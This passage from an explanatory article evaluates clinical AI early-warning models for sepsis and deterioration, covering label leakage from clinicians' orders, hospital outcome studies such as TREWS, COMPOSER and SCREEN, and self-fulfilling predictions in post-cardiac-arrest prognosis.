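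For each patient, the researchers took the highest score before a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier:

| Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole stay, including after onset | 0.87 |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 |
| Also before any order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Also before any order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| Also before any blood culture | 0.53 |
| Also before any lactate test or blood culture | 0.49 |
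| Also before the earliest of all four | 0.47 |

The paper's abstract gives the AUROC of 0.47. The 0.53 in press accounts comes from the row for blood cultures alone, which still includes scores from after a lactate test or an antibiotic order. The university used the 0.53 in its press release, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Becker's Hospital Review described the AUROCs as the share of high-risk patients the model correctly identified, but that share is the sensitivity. Sensitivity was 79% over the whole stay, 38% before patients met the sepsis criteria and 20% before the earliest order. Precision across the same three periods fell from 16% to 8% and then to 5%.

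Copying clinicians' suspicion can explain only part of the Epic model's fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model lost 0.15 and the comparison model lost 0.09, so a rough estimate of the orders' contribution is 0.06.

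Much of the rest is probably because the task is harder. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, so an earlier cut-off left very little data. The median record held 79 laboratory and medication orders when the patient met the criteria, but only 22 at the first sign of recognition.

The test design probably also lowered the figures. The reported precision and sensitivity imply that the model flagged about a fifth of patients without sepsis at each of the three main cut-offs. This would be surprising if the researchers had shortened those patients' records too, so they apparently shortened only the records of septic patients. Patients without sepsis therefore had their whole stay, a median of 86 hours, to reach a high peak score. As in other peak-score tests, this can lower the AUROC, even below 0.5. Onset matching would have given a fairer comparison. The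 AUROC of 0.47 is therefore not evidence that the model ranks patients backwards, but a sensitivity of 20% before the earliest order is poor for an early warning system.

Epic told Becker's that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and found that the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower and patients got antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. These findings are compatible with the AUROCs, because an alarm that comes after staff suspect sepsis could still speed up treatment.

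### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees trained on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, each of which had retrained it. They used the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a body-fluid culture as the time when staff recognized sepsis.

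| | AUROC before Sepsis-3 onset | AUROC before recognition | Median lead over recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

The AUROC hardly falls when the cut-off moves to the first order, which is much better evidence of early warning than there was for the original model. The lead times cover only the septic patients the model caught, at thresholds set for 60% sensitivity, and a quarter of the warnings in Oregon gave almost no lead time. Precision per encounter was between 13% and 26%. The alarms were live, so they may have prompted some of the orders.

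At Michigan, the original model had an AUROC of 0.47 before recognition in the 2024 study, and the new model had 0.80 in the new study. The change of model doesn't explain the whole difference, because the new study also used another definition of sepsis and included emergency visits. Patients without sepsis therefore stayed a median of 17 hours instead of 86, which gave their scores less time to reach a high peak. Even the original model reached an AUROC of 0.84 before onset at one of the four systems. But on the same patients, the new model did better than the original at all four, both before onset and before recognition.

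These figures leave out some septic patients. In the first hour, the new version gives no reliable score without a complete blood count, a routine test that staff still have to order. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count result. These patients made up 10% to 30% of septic encounters, depending on the site.

Dutta and colleagues applied the 2024 cut-offs in their silent test of the new version, where no alarm could influence an order. They conclude that accuracy did not fall significantly before clinical recognition. Their Sepsis-3 results don't support this. Removing scores after the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference, but they defined Sepsis-3 onset as the earliest culture or antibiotic, so there was almost nothing to remove. Removing scores after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89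 to 0.75.

AUPRC rose at the same time, from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests the cut-off changed the mix of patients as well as the hours. If the analysis kept mainly patients who had a lactate test, sepsis would be more common among them, and those without sepsis would be sicker and harder to tell apart from those with it. The 0.75 may therefore make the model look more dependent on lactate orders than it is.

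A third evaluation tested the standard version without retraining. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran it silently on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's peak score, but 0.62 when they assessed the scores hour by hour with an eight-hour horizon. About 4% of the hourly positive predictions were correct. The model caught 62% of septic patients, with a median lead time of two hours. But onset in this study required a culture order, an antibiotic order and worsening signs of organ failure. If onset came only when all three were present, many of those warnings could have come after the first order, as in patient A.

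### Why these results may not hold in the ICU

All of these cohorts are hospital-wide, and most of their patients were never in intensive care. Wong and colleagues did not report ICU patients separately. Dutta and colleagues found the model much less accurate in the ICU than in the emergency department, as noted earlier, but did not report its ICU accuracy before recognition. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a nine-hospital study in which the original model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, and ICU patients resemble that population.

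It is also harder to tell when ICU staff first suspected infection. Many patients arrive with cultures taken and antibiotics running, and blood gas machines often report lactate whether or not anyone is worried about infection. A cut-off at the first lactate or first antibiotic could therefore exclude nearly the whole stay. A new antibiotic, or new cultures after some days without any, would be a better marker. Nobody has yet used such markers to show how early the Epic model warns ICU staff.

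### Cutting the record at first suspicion

The first check to run, which Kamran and colleagues used, is to discard every score after the first sign that staff suspected the event. For patient A, this leaves the scores up to hour 43. With onset at hour 48 and a six-hour horizon, only two of the six positive hours (42 and 43) remain. An alternative is to treat the first order as the event, so that hours 38 to 43 become positive and the model has to predict the suspicion itself. With either method, patients without sepsis need a comparable end point. Patient B's record, for example, could also end at hour 44.

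The choice of marker matters, as the Michigan table shows. Doctors often order cultures because they strongly suspect an infection, while lactate tests have many other uses, so the check is worth repeating with several markers. No marker captures unrecorded suspicion, such as that of a nurse who starts taking blood pressure more often before calling a doctor. Those extra measurements stay in the record after the cut, so even a good result before the first order may partly reflect clinical judgement.

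Cutting the record can't help with sepsis that staff never suspect. The Sepsis-3 label requires cultures and antibiotics, so a patient who received neither counts as negative. An alarm for that patient would count as false, even though it might be the most useful kind. To find such cases, experts have to review charts, including those of patients who were flagged but not treated.

Predictions of death need a similar cutoff. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a 2025 guide, gives the example of a model that predicts death when staff disconnect the ventilator after the family decides to withdraw care. The guide suggests including contact with palliative care in the definition of the outcome, which would move the event closer to when staff expected the death.

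### Testing without orders and missing-value flags

The next step is to retrain the model without antibiotics, cultures and other order-based inputs, then compare the two versions before and after the cut-off. If the full model is better only after the first order, its advantage comes too late for early warning. If it is also better before that order, some other orders may carry useful information about the patient's general condition. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a 2026 review, recommends a related check when cultures or antibiotics help define the label, which is to repeat the analysis with a definition that leaves out antibiotics.

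Removing the orders themselves may not be enough, because many models also receive a flag showing whether each laboratory value is missing. When a lactate result appears in patient A's record, the flag changes even if the lactate is normal, and the model can learn that a test usually means somebody was worried. Dropping the flags doesn't always solve this. Boosted trees, such as those in the second Epic model, can handle missing values directly, so they can learn to treat "no lactate" differently from any lactate value. A stricter test removes the laboratory variable altogether.

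Researchers can also run the opposite experiment and train a model only on which tests staff ordered and when, without any results. If it predicts nearly as well as the full model, as the models based on charges did for in-hospital death, the full model may add little to what staff have already worked out.

A hospital can keep orders in the model it uses, because they can improve predictions of outcomes for patients already under investigation. But a hospital that buys the model to find unsuspected sepsis needs accuracy results for predictions made before the orders, because accuracy afterwards is irrelevant to that purpose.

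### Using the time a result became available

Laboratory values often have two times, when staff drew the sample and when the result reached the record. Suppose staff draw blood from patient A at hour 44 and the laboratory reports a high lactate at hour 45. If the dataset stores the value at hour 44, a retrospective test lets the model raise an alarm an hour before it could have done so at the bedside. The gap is longer for blood cultures, because bacteria can take a day or more to grow. The dataset should store the time staff placed the order and, for the result, the time the laboratory released it.

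Some datasets don't record when results were released, so researchers must assume a delay. In *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values*, a 2026 ICU study, the model estimates a blood value at hour *t* and can use blood gas and metabolic results only from hour *t* − 2 or earlier. Such a rule excludes some results that staff would already have had, but that is a smaller error than giving the model results that had not yet been released.

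Diagnosis codes are a more extreme case, because hospitals finalise them after discharge. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* describes models that use these codes to predict outcomes of the same admission, although the MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV documentation warns against this. A code for brain death, for example, makes in-hospital death very easy to predict.

### Comparing alarms with clinicians' judgement

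A model may pass all these checks and still find only patients whom staff were about to recognise anyway. The remaining check is to compare the model with the clinicians. The 2021 validation did this crudely by counting the flagged patients who had not received timely antibiotics. Wong and colleagues measured how long before the first order the alert came. This is more precise about timing, but it leaves out the septic patients whom staff recognised and the model missed.

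A fuller comparison would count how often, in the same patients, the alarm came first, staff acted first, or the model never raised an alarm. It would also compare the model's false alarms with the cultures and antibiotics that staff ordered for patients who turned out not to have sepsis. A model that is three hours faster than the doctors but wrong far more often only reflects a different balance between time and accuracy.

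Orders don't fully record what doctors suspect, because a doctor may suspect sepsis and reasonably decide to wait. In a silent trial, researchers could ask nurses and doctors at fixed times how likely they think sepsis is, without showing them the model's score, and then compare their estimates with it. This would take staff time, but it would measure their suspicion before it led to an order.

### When a late alarm can still help

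Staff who suspect sepsis don't always treat it promptly, so discarding every alarm after the first order may exclude some that could have sped up treatment. In the Michigan data, the first order was a lactate test in 47.1% of stays and a blood culture in 20.0%, but an antibiotic in only 23.7%. A doctor who orders a test may still be undecided, and the result may arrive when that doctor is busy with another patient or has gone home. If patient A's antibiotics had not started until hour 50, an alarm at hour 46 could have brought them forward by up to four hours. PSQH's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis* describes a randomised study in one emergency department, where a warning that also went to pharmacists cut the time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours.

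The argument is sound, but the original Epic model still ranked patients poorly. Kamran and colleagues used predictions made before the first antibiotic or fluid order, which included alarms between a test and treatment, and the AUROC was only 0.55. For the second version, Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 before the first antibiotic order, so there is much stronger evidence that it could be useful between a test and treatment.

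Instead of a late alarm, a hospital could also program a much simpler reminder, with no prediction model, for any patient who still has no antibiotics two hours after a blood culture. Studies should therefore report separate results for alarms that come before the first order, between suspicion and treatment, and after treatment has started. For alarms between suspicion and treatment, the model has to perform better than the reminder.

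## Acting on alerts: what hospital studies found

A warning that comes before staff suspect a problem helps the patient only if they then change the treatment in time. Researchers have tested this in hospitals by measuring how soon patients got antibiotics and counting deaths. Most of these studies were in emergency departments and ordinary wards, not ICUs. ICU nurses usually look after one or two patients each, so they are more likely to notice a problem before an alert appears.

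### From alert to treatment

An alert helps only if a nurse or doctor sees it, believes it enough to check the patient, confirms that the condition is present and starts treatment earlier than they otherwise would have. The most complete figures on these steps come from TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), a sepsis model developed at Johns Hopkins, because staff record their judgement of each alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS generated 31,591 alerts across 469,419 encounters at five hospitals over two years. Staff evaluated 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated, or about a third of all alerts.

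With other systems, far more alerts go unacknowledged. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes this to alarm fatigue and workload as much as to the model. By contrast, nurses answered about 94% of the alerts from COMPOSER, a neural network used in two emergency departments in San Diego. The alert appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that in about 55% of cases, nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately.

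Staff may also see an alert and do little about it. In SCREEN, a trial of sepsis alerts in five Saudi hospitals, nurses acknowledged the alert for 73% of the patients who triggered one. But according to Critical Care Reviews' summary of the trial, only 14% of the patients with an alert had a lactate test within 12 hours, compared with 10% when the alerts stayed hidden.

Even when staff act, treatment may come only slightly sooner. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies, only three of which measured what happened after the alert. One of the three was a cluster-randomised trial in a Thai emergency department, where 68% of septic patients got antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without it.

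If those additional patients got antibiotics two hours sooner, and if delay causes the 4% rise in the odds of death per hour that Seymour and colleagues found, mortality among all septic patients would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points. Three of the studies below report reductions of 1.9 to 4.5 points, so faster antibiotics alone probably can't explain them.

### Confirmed and unconfirmed TREWS alerts

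The main outcome study of TREWS is *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* by Adams and colleagues (2022). TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covers the 6,877 who had sepsis and triggered an alert before they received antibiotics. When staff confirmed the alert within three hours, adjusted in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not (a relative reduction of 18.7%). Patients with prompt confirmation also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

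All 6,877 patients triggered an alert that staff could see, so the study compares quick responses with slow or missing ones. It can't show what would have happened without TREWS. As in the studies of antibiotic timing, clear cases also tend to get a faster response than puzzling ones. An overcrowded unit may be slow to answer alerts and slow to provide other care.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that prompt confirmation has no effect at all on survival, and that staff promptly confirm 80% of 1,000 clear cases but only 40% of 1,000 puzzling ones:

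| | Clear cases (10% die) | Puzzling cases (20% die) | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 800 | 400 | 160 of 1,200 | 13.3% |
| Not confirmed promptly | 200 | 600 | 140 of 800 | 17.5% |

The promptly confirmed group does 4.2 points better even though the response made no difference. Adams and colleagues adjusted for severity and other recorded characteristics, but the record has no direct measure of how puzzling a case looked at the bedside. The bias can also make prompt responses look less helpful than they are if staff respond fastest to the sickest patients.

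Nurses' answers to COMPOSER alerts show this kind of confounding in real data. Boussina and colleagues compared times to antibiotics after adjusting for age, sex, severity, other illnesses and how busy the department was. When the nurse promised to notify a doctor, antibiotics came about 20 hours sooner than when the nurse closed the alert without answering. But they also came about 13 hours sooner than in that same comparison group when the nurse answered "no infection suspected", though the confidence interval for that difference just includes zero. Dismissing an alert shouldn't speed up treatment, so much of the 20-hour difference probably reflects which patients and nurses were in each group. The researchers say faster antibiotics could plausibly explain COMPOSER's effect on mortality, but this comparison only weakly supports that explanation.

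There is also some doubt about how early TREWS warns. At the hospital described in *Human–machine teaming*, clinicians had asked for a version that waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. Waiting probably made the alerts more believable, but it shifted the system from predicting sepsis towards detecting it.

### COMPOSER before and after

COMPOSER estimates the risk of sepsis within the next four hours. Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the alert went live with 1,152 from the 145 days after. All met the Sepsis-3 criteria within 12 hours of arriving at the emergency department.

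Mortality was 10.3% before the alert and 9.5% after, a fall of 0.8 percentage points. The widely quoted 17% reduction instead compares the 9.5% with the 11.4% that a statistical model, fitted to the earlier period, predicted without the alert. More than half of the reported benefit is therefore a predicted rise that did not happen. Some rise was reasonable to expect, because the alert went live in December and sepsis deaths tend to increase in winter. But the model estimated the winter effect from an earlier period affected by COVID-19, and its 95% interval for the expected mortality was 9.8% to 13.0%.

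The change in care was also small relative to the estimated effect on survival. The share of patients who got antibiotics on time was 84.6%, against an expected 82.8%. Even if all 1,152 patients counted towards this measure, only about 21 more than expected got antibiotics on time, while the researchers estimate that 22 more survived. Compliance with the full set of recommended sepsis treatments increased more, to 53.4% against an expected 48.4%.

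COMPOSER produced 235 alerts a month, and in earlier work 20% of its positive predictions were correct. At that precision, only about 225 septic patients would have had an alert during the study, and alerts would have had to save one in ten of them to explain the result. Precision may have been higher in use, and the six months of staff surveys and teaching before the launch could also have helped patients who never triggered an alert. The result is better evidence for the whole programme than for the model.

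Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites, a "safety net" hospital that serves many poor and uninsured patients. The number of septic patients rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day. The increase could be seasonal, or the alerts could have led staff to culture and treat milder infections that then met the definition of sepsis, which would lower the mortality rate without preventing any deaths. The median SOFA score at onset was 2 in both periods, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

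### Alerts that go straight to a rapid response team

A nurse who receives an alert still has to persuade a doctor to come. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, removed that step by sending alerts to the phones of its rapid response teams, critical care staff who assess deteriorating patients on the wards. The team receives an alert when a patient's Epic Deterioration Index rises above 60. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes the index as a score built from 31 variables and updated every 15 minutes. Nahass and colleagues published the group's results in NEJM AI in 2026.

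The study covers 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. After the change, the share of their stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. The adjusted odds of death fell by 18%, equivalent to mortality falling from 23.1% to about 19.8%, which is about three quarters of the unadjusted drop.

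This was another before-and-after comparison, so other improvements in care during those years could have contributed. The size of the effect again suggests that more than the alert was involved. Roughly one in four additional team visits would have had to prevent a death to produce the whole adjusted benefit. Earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway may account for some of the benefit. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and direct notification.

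The Epic index isn't unusually accurate, so accuracy can't be the explanation. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six warning scores at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The Epic index had an AUROC of 0.81, slightly below the 0.83 of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which a nurse can add up by hand from vital signs.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), a smaller study of the same index, used a design that deals better with confounding. It followed 9,938 patients at one academic hospital and used regression discontinuity to compare those scoring just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should be nearly identical except for the alert. Alerts were associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of a rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest.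 This result applies only to patients near the threshold. The study also counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, while at RWJBarnabas the calls were how the system was supposed to help. An alert that brings a doctor to the bedside early could reduce the number of calls without preventing any deaths.

Older randomised trials were less encouraging. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review, describes one with 19,116 patients in which alerts went to nurse managers. The alerts were highly specific for later transfer to intensive care or death, but sending them did not change the rate of either. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, a rapid response team received alerts for some patients but not for others. Intensive care transfers were 17.8% in the first group and 18.2% in the second. With only 571 patients, this trial could easily have missed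 a benefit of the size reported at RWJBarnabas, but it shows that sending alerts to the right team does not guarantee a visible effect.

### SCREEN and CONCERN

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2025) reports SCREEN, the largest randomised trial of sepsis alerts described here. The trial's alert used no machine learning. It appeared when a patient had at least two of the three quick SOFA signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low systolic blood pressure and an altered mental state. The alert therefore detected illness that had already begun.

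The trial used a *stepped wedge* design. According to its *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, the software ran on all 45 wards from the start, but staff could not see the alerts at first. Every two months, five more wards switched to visible alerts in random order. Every ward therefore gets visible alerts eventually, and at most times the wards still without them serve as a comparison group. But patients on wards with visible alerts are, on average, admitted later, so other changes over time can look like an effect of the alerts.

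SCREEN ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the COVID-19 pandemic began partway through the trial. In the group with visible alerts, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 at admission, compared with 5.2% in the other group. Before adjustment, in-hospital death rates were similar, at 3.2% with visible alerts (937 of 29,442 patients) and 3.1% without (961 of 30,613). After adjustment for the time period and the grouping of patients in wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%), which corresponds to one death prevented for every 206 patients screened.

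The analysis had to adjust for time, and its plan specified this in advance. The later patients also seem to have been sicker, so the unadjusted comparison could plausibly have hidden a benefit. But the estimated benefit depends entirely on how well the statistical model separated the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic. About 15% of the screened patients triggered an alert, so the estimate implies one death prevented for every 30 patients who triggered one. That would be a large effect for a simple rule that raised the share of patients tested for lactate by four percentage points.

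The CONCERN trial found the clearest difference in deaths. According to its protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the trial's machine-learning model uses patterns in nurses' documentation as a sign of their concern. It does not rely mainly on measurements such as blood pressure. A score based on staff suspicion can still help here because it shows one nurse's concern to the rest of the team, who may not have noticed it.

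The researchers randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports in-hospital mortality of 0.55% on units with the warning score and 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death per 250 patients. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25% more common with the score, although the protocol aimed to reduce them. The additional transfers may partly explain the lower mortality, since some deteriorating patients need intensive care.

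CONCERN is stronger evidence than the before-and-after studies because it was randomised. But its result is based on roughly 450 deaths, and only 74 units were randomised, so chance differences between units matter more than you would expect from the number of patients. Mortality was below 1%, so few of the patients can have been as ill as those in a typical ICU.

### How much of this applies to the ICU?

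Some of these systems do not run in intensive care. RWJBarnabas blocks its alerts for patients already receiving ICU-level care, and COMPOSER stops alerting once a patient leaves the care of the emergency nurses. Much of the benefit of a ward alert may come from bringing a critical care specialist to the patient, and an ICU patient already has one nearby.

Boussina and colleagues cite one randomised trial from intensive care, by Shimabukuro and colleagues (2017). It assigned 142 patients to care with or without a machine-learning alert for severe sepsis. In-hospital mortality was 9.0% with the alert and 21.3% without it. The size of this difference is unreliable because it is based on only 22 deaths, six with the alert and 16 without. Four more deaths in the alert group would have halved it. Small trials that find a benefit also tend to exaggerate it. The result is a good reason to run a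 large ICU trial, but not to expect alerts to cut mortality by more than half.

*AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of 2,080,765 hospital encounters in Denmark, published in The Lancet Digital Health, that gives a different reason to think machine learning might be more useful in the ICU. The researchers compared how well NEWS and boosted decision trees, which also used laboratory results and medical history, predicted death within 24 hours. Across all patients, the more complex model correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS. Among patients with a NEWS of 7 or more, whose vital signs were already very abnormal, it identified 78.1 more.

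ICU patients are more like this high-risk group than like the average ward patient. But 78.1 per 10,000 is still fewer than one patient in 100. The study also measured extra correct predictions in past records from 15 hospitals, so despite the article's title, it can't show that the scores save lives or help patients in other ways.

### What happens when the alert is wrong

Unneeded treatment is the most obvious risk. When staff in SCREEN could see the alerts, 80.8% of the patients who triggered one got new antibiotics during their ward stay, compared with 72.2% when they couldn't. The share given intravenous fluids within 12 hours doubled, from 6.8% to 14.4%. The trial did not determine how many of these treatments were unnecessary, but it did count some of the possible consequences across all patients:

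| | Visible alerts | Hidden alerts | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 |
| New resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 |
| Emergency call for cardiac arrest or a similar crisis | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 |

*C. difficile* is a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics, so its increase is consistent with overuse of antibiotics. The fall in resistant bacteria doesn't fit that explanation, nor does the nearly equal number of antibiotic-free days in the two groups. Too much fluid can harm the kidneys, but so can COVID-19, which was more common in the group with visible alerts. The findings of harm depend on the same statistical adjustment as the finding of lower mortality, so it would be inconsistent to accept the benefit and dismiss the harms.

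COMPOSER's evaluation has no such figures. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study patients who turned out not to have sepsis, including any who received antibiotics because of the alert. If 80% of the alerts were false, the evaluation left out most of the patients the system affected.

Alerts may also draw staff away from other patients. The studies of TREWS, COMPOSER and the RWJBarnabas system can't show this because they followed only septic or high-risk patients. SCREEN and CONCERN counted deaths among everyone admitted to the participating wards and units, including any caused by distraction there, and neither total rose after adjustment. However, a rapid response team serves the whole hospital, so 12 more calls per 100 high-risk stays could delay its visits elsewhere. Nahass and colleagues' analysis of high-risk patients can't show whether that happened.

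A low score may falsely reassure a doctor, who then delays a blood culture they would otherwise have ordered. Boussina and colleagues set COMPOSER's threshold for 80% sensitivity, so one in five positive cases would fall below it. To measure the harm, researchers would have to compare how quickly staff treated such patients before and after the system was introduced. The COMPOSER paper reports times to antibiotics by the nurse's response to the alert, but not for septic patients who had no alert. The TREWS and RWJBarnabas studies analysed only patients whose scores crossed the alert threshold. The overall death rates in SCREEN and CONCERN make widespread harm from false reassurance less likely, but they can't rule out harm to a small group of patients whom the alerts missed.

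An experiment with written cases gives direct evidence that clinicians follow wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients With Acute Respiratory Failure*, asked 457 clinicians to judge whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Their accuracy was 73.0% without help. It rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw predictions from a standard model and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased one. Showing them which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. Errors might be less common at the bedside, where clinicians, unlike those in the experiment, can examine patients and ask colleagues, but they also face interruptions there that make it tempting to accept a prediction.

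### Should an alert prompt a review or a treatment?

All five main systems prompted someone to look at the patient or consider the next step, and none started treatment automatically, so these studies can't show how automatic treatment would compare. The choice between prompting someone and treating automatically depends on how often the alert is wrong and how much harm a wrong response does.

As in Foo and Chang's escalation example, acting on an alert is worthwhile when the probability that it is true exceeds *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*), where *B* is the benefit of acting on a true alert and *H* is the harm of acting on a false one.

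Take an invented case in which early action on a true alert is worth 20 units. An unnecessary review costs 1 unit of staff time, and unnecessary antibiotics and fluids cost 10. A review is then worthwhile if at least 5% of alerts are true, while immediate treatment requires at least 33%. With an alert precision of 20%, the hospital should send somebody to check but not treat every patient who triggers an alert. (A review also delays treatment a little, so its benefit is really somewhat below 20.)

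For every 100 TREWS alerts that staff evaluated, they did not confirm sepsis in 62 patients. If they had skipped this review and treated every alert as sepsis, they would have given those 62 patients antibiotics. Some of them may have had sepsis that the staff failed to recognise, but most of the treatment would probably have been unnecessary.

With this approach, staff may not review the alert. Staff had not evaluated 27% of TREWS alerts after three hours, by which time a patient with probable sepsis should already have received antibiotics under SCCM's guidelines. A hospital can send unanswered alerts to a second person after a set time, which is much safer than letting the software order the drugs. There is even less time for a review when a patient is in septic shock, but the patient's blood pressure is already dangerously low, and staff should respond to that immediately whatever the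 model predicts.

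## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Staff act on a prediction to change the patient's outcome. The record shows the outcome after they acted, and nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. Anyone who compares the prediction with the record can therefore misjudge whether the prediction was right.

In an invented example, a model predicts that 40 comatose patients won't recover. Doctors withdraw life support from all 40, and all of them die, so the model's recorded precision is 100%. With continued support, eight of them might have recovered, which would have made the precision 80%.

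In a hypothetical example, a model raises alarms for 100 patients whose circulation will fail without treatment. Staff respond to every alarm, and treatment prevents 40 of the failures. Those 40 alarms count as false, so recorded precision is 60% even though every alarm was correct.

The prediction about the comatose patients is *self-fulfilling*, because acting on it helps to bring about the predicted outcome. The alarms are *self-defeating*, because acting on them prevents the outcome they predict. A hospital that compared the two models by precision would therefore keep the one that may have caused eight deaths and have doubts about the one that prevented 40 failures.

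### Deaths after withdrawal of life support

Self-fulfilling predictions are a serious problem in research on coma after cardiac arrest, because most of the patients die after a decision to limit or withdraw treatment. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) followed 2,391 comatose patients at one centre. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and survived to discharge, and 340 were declared brain-dead or left hospital unresponsive. Another 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome, and 564 died of organ failure or another arrest.

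Suppose doctors believe that a certain EEG pattern rules out recovery, and they withdraw life support from every patient who has it. All of these patients die, including any who might have recovered. The next study finds that the pattern predicts death perfectly, which makes doctors more confident in it. A model trained on the same records learns the same rule, and no test on those records can expose the mistake. The ethics paper *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* argues that a doctor who withdraws life support from a patient because of a wrong prognosis never finds out it was wrong, and so can't learn from it.

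Researchers have no good way to handle these deaths. Counting them all as poor outcomes assumes that every withdrawal was justified. Leaving them out removes many of the patients who looked worst. It also makes the resulting model hard to apply to a new patient, because nobody knows yet whether support will be withdrawn. Elmer and colleagues also calculated that counting every uncertain death as a possible recovery raises the share of good outcomes in their cohort from 26% to 86%, a range too wide to be useful.

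They therefore asked 38 experts to review the 1,431 uncertain deaths, in groups of three or four, and estimate each patient's chance of waking and surviving to discharge with continued support. In 913 cases (64%), at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, though one optimistic reviewer was enough to meet that threshold. All the reviewers agreed on at least 1% in 227 cases (16%), and on at least 10% in only 18. The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had gained their experience without seeing what happens when support continues, so their estimates may contain the same bias.

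Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, had a better comparison. They took patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn support more than 72 hours after the arrest. They matched them to similar patients in South Korea and Italy, in groups where withdrawal was rare or did not happen. The matching included the number of unfavourable signs from the European guidelines, such as absent eye reflexes or a severely abnormal EEG. The table gives the number who were independent in basic daily activities six months later:

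| | Support withdrawn | Matched patients, support continued |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more unfavourable signs, Korean match | 0 of 133 | 0 of 133 |
| Two or more unfavourable signs, Italian match | 0 of 69 | 0 of 69 |
| All patients, Korean match | 1 of 298 | 55 of 298 (18%) |
| All patients, Italian match | 0 of 166 | 43 of 166 (26%) |

When patients had two or more signs, the prediction of a poor outcome remained accurate even if doctors continued life support. Between 15% and 25% of those matched patients survived, all with severe disability, which withdrawing support is partly meant to avoid.

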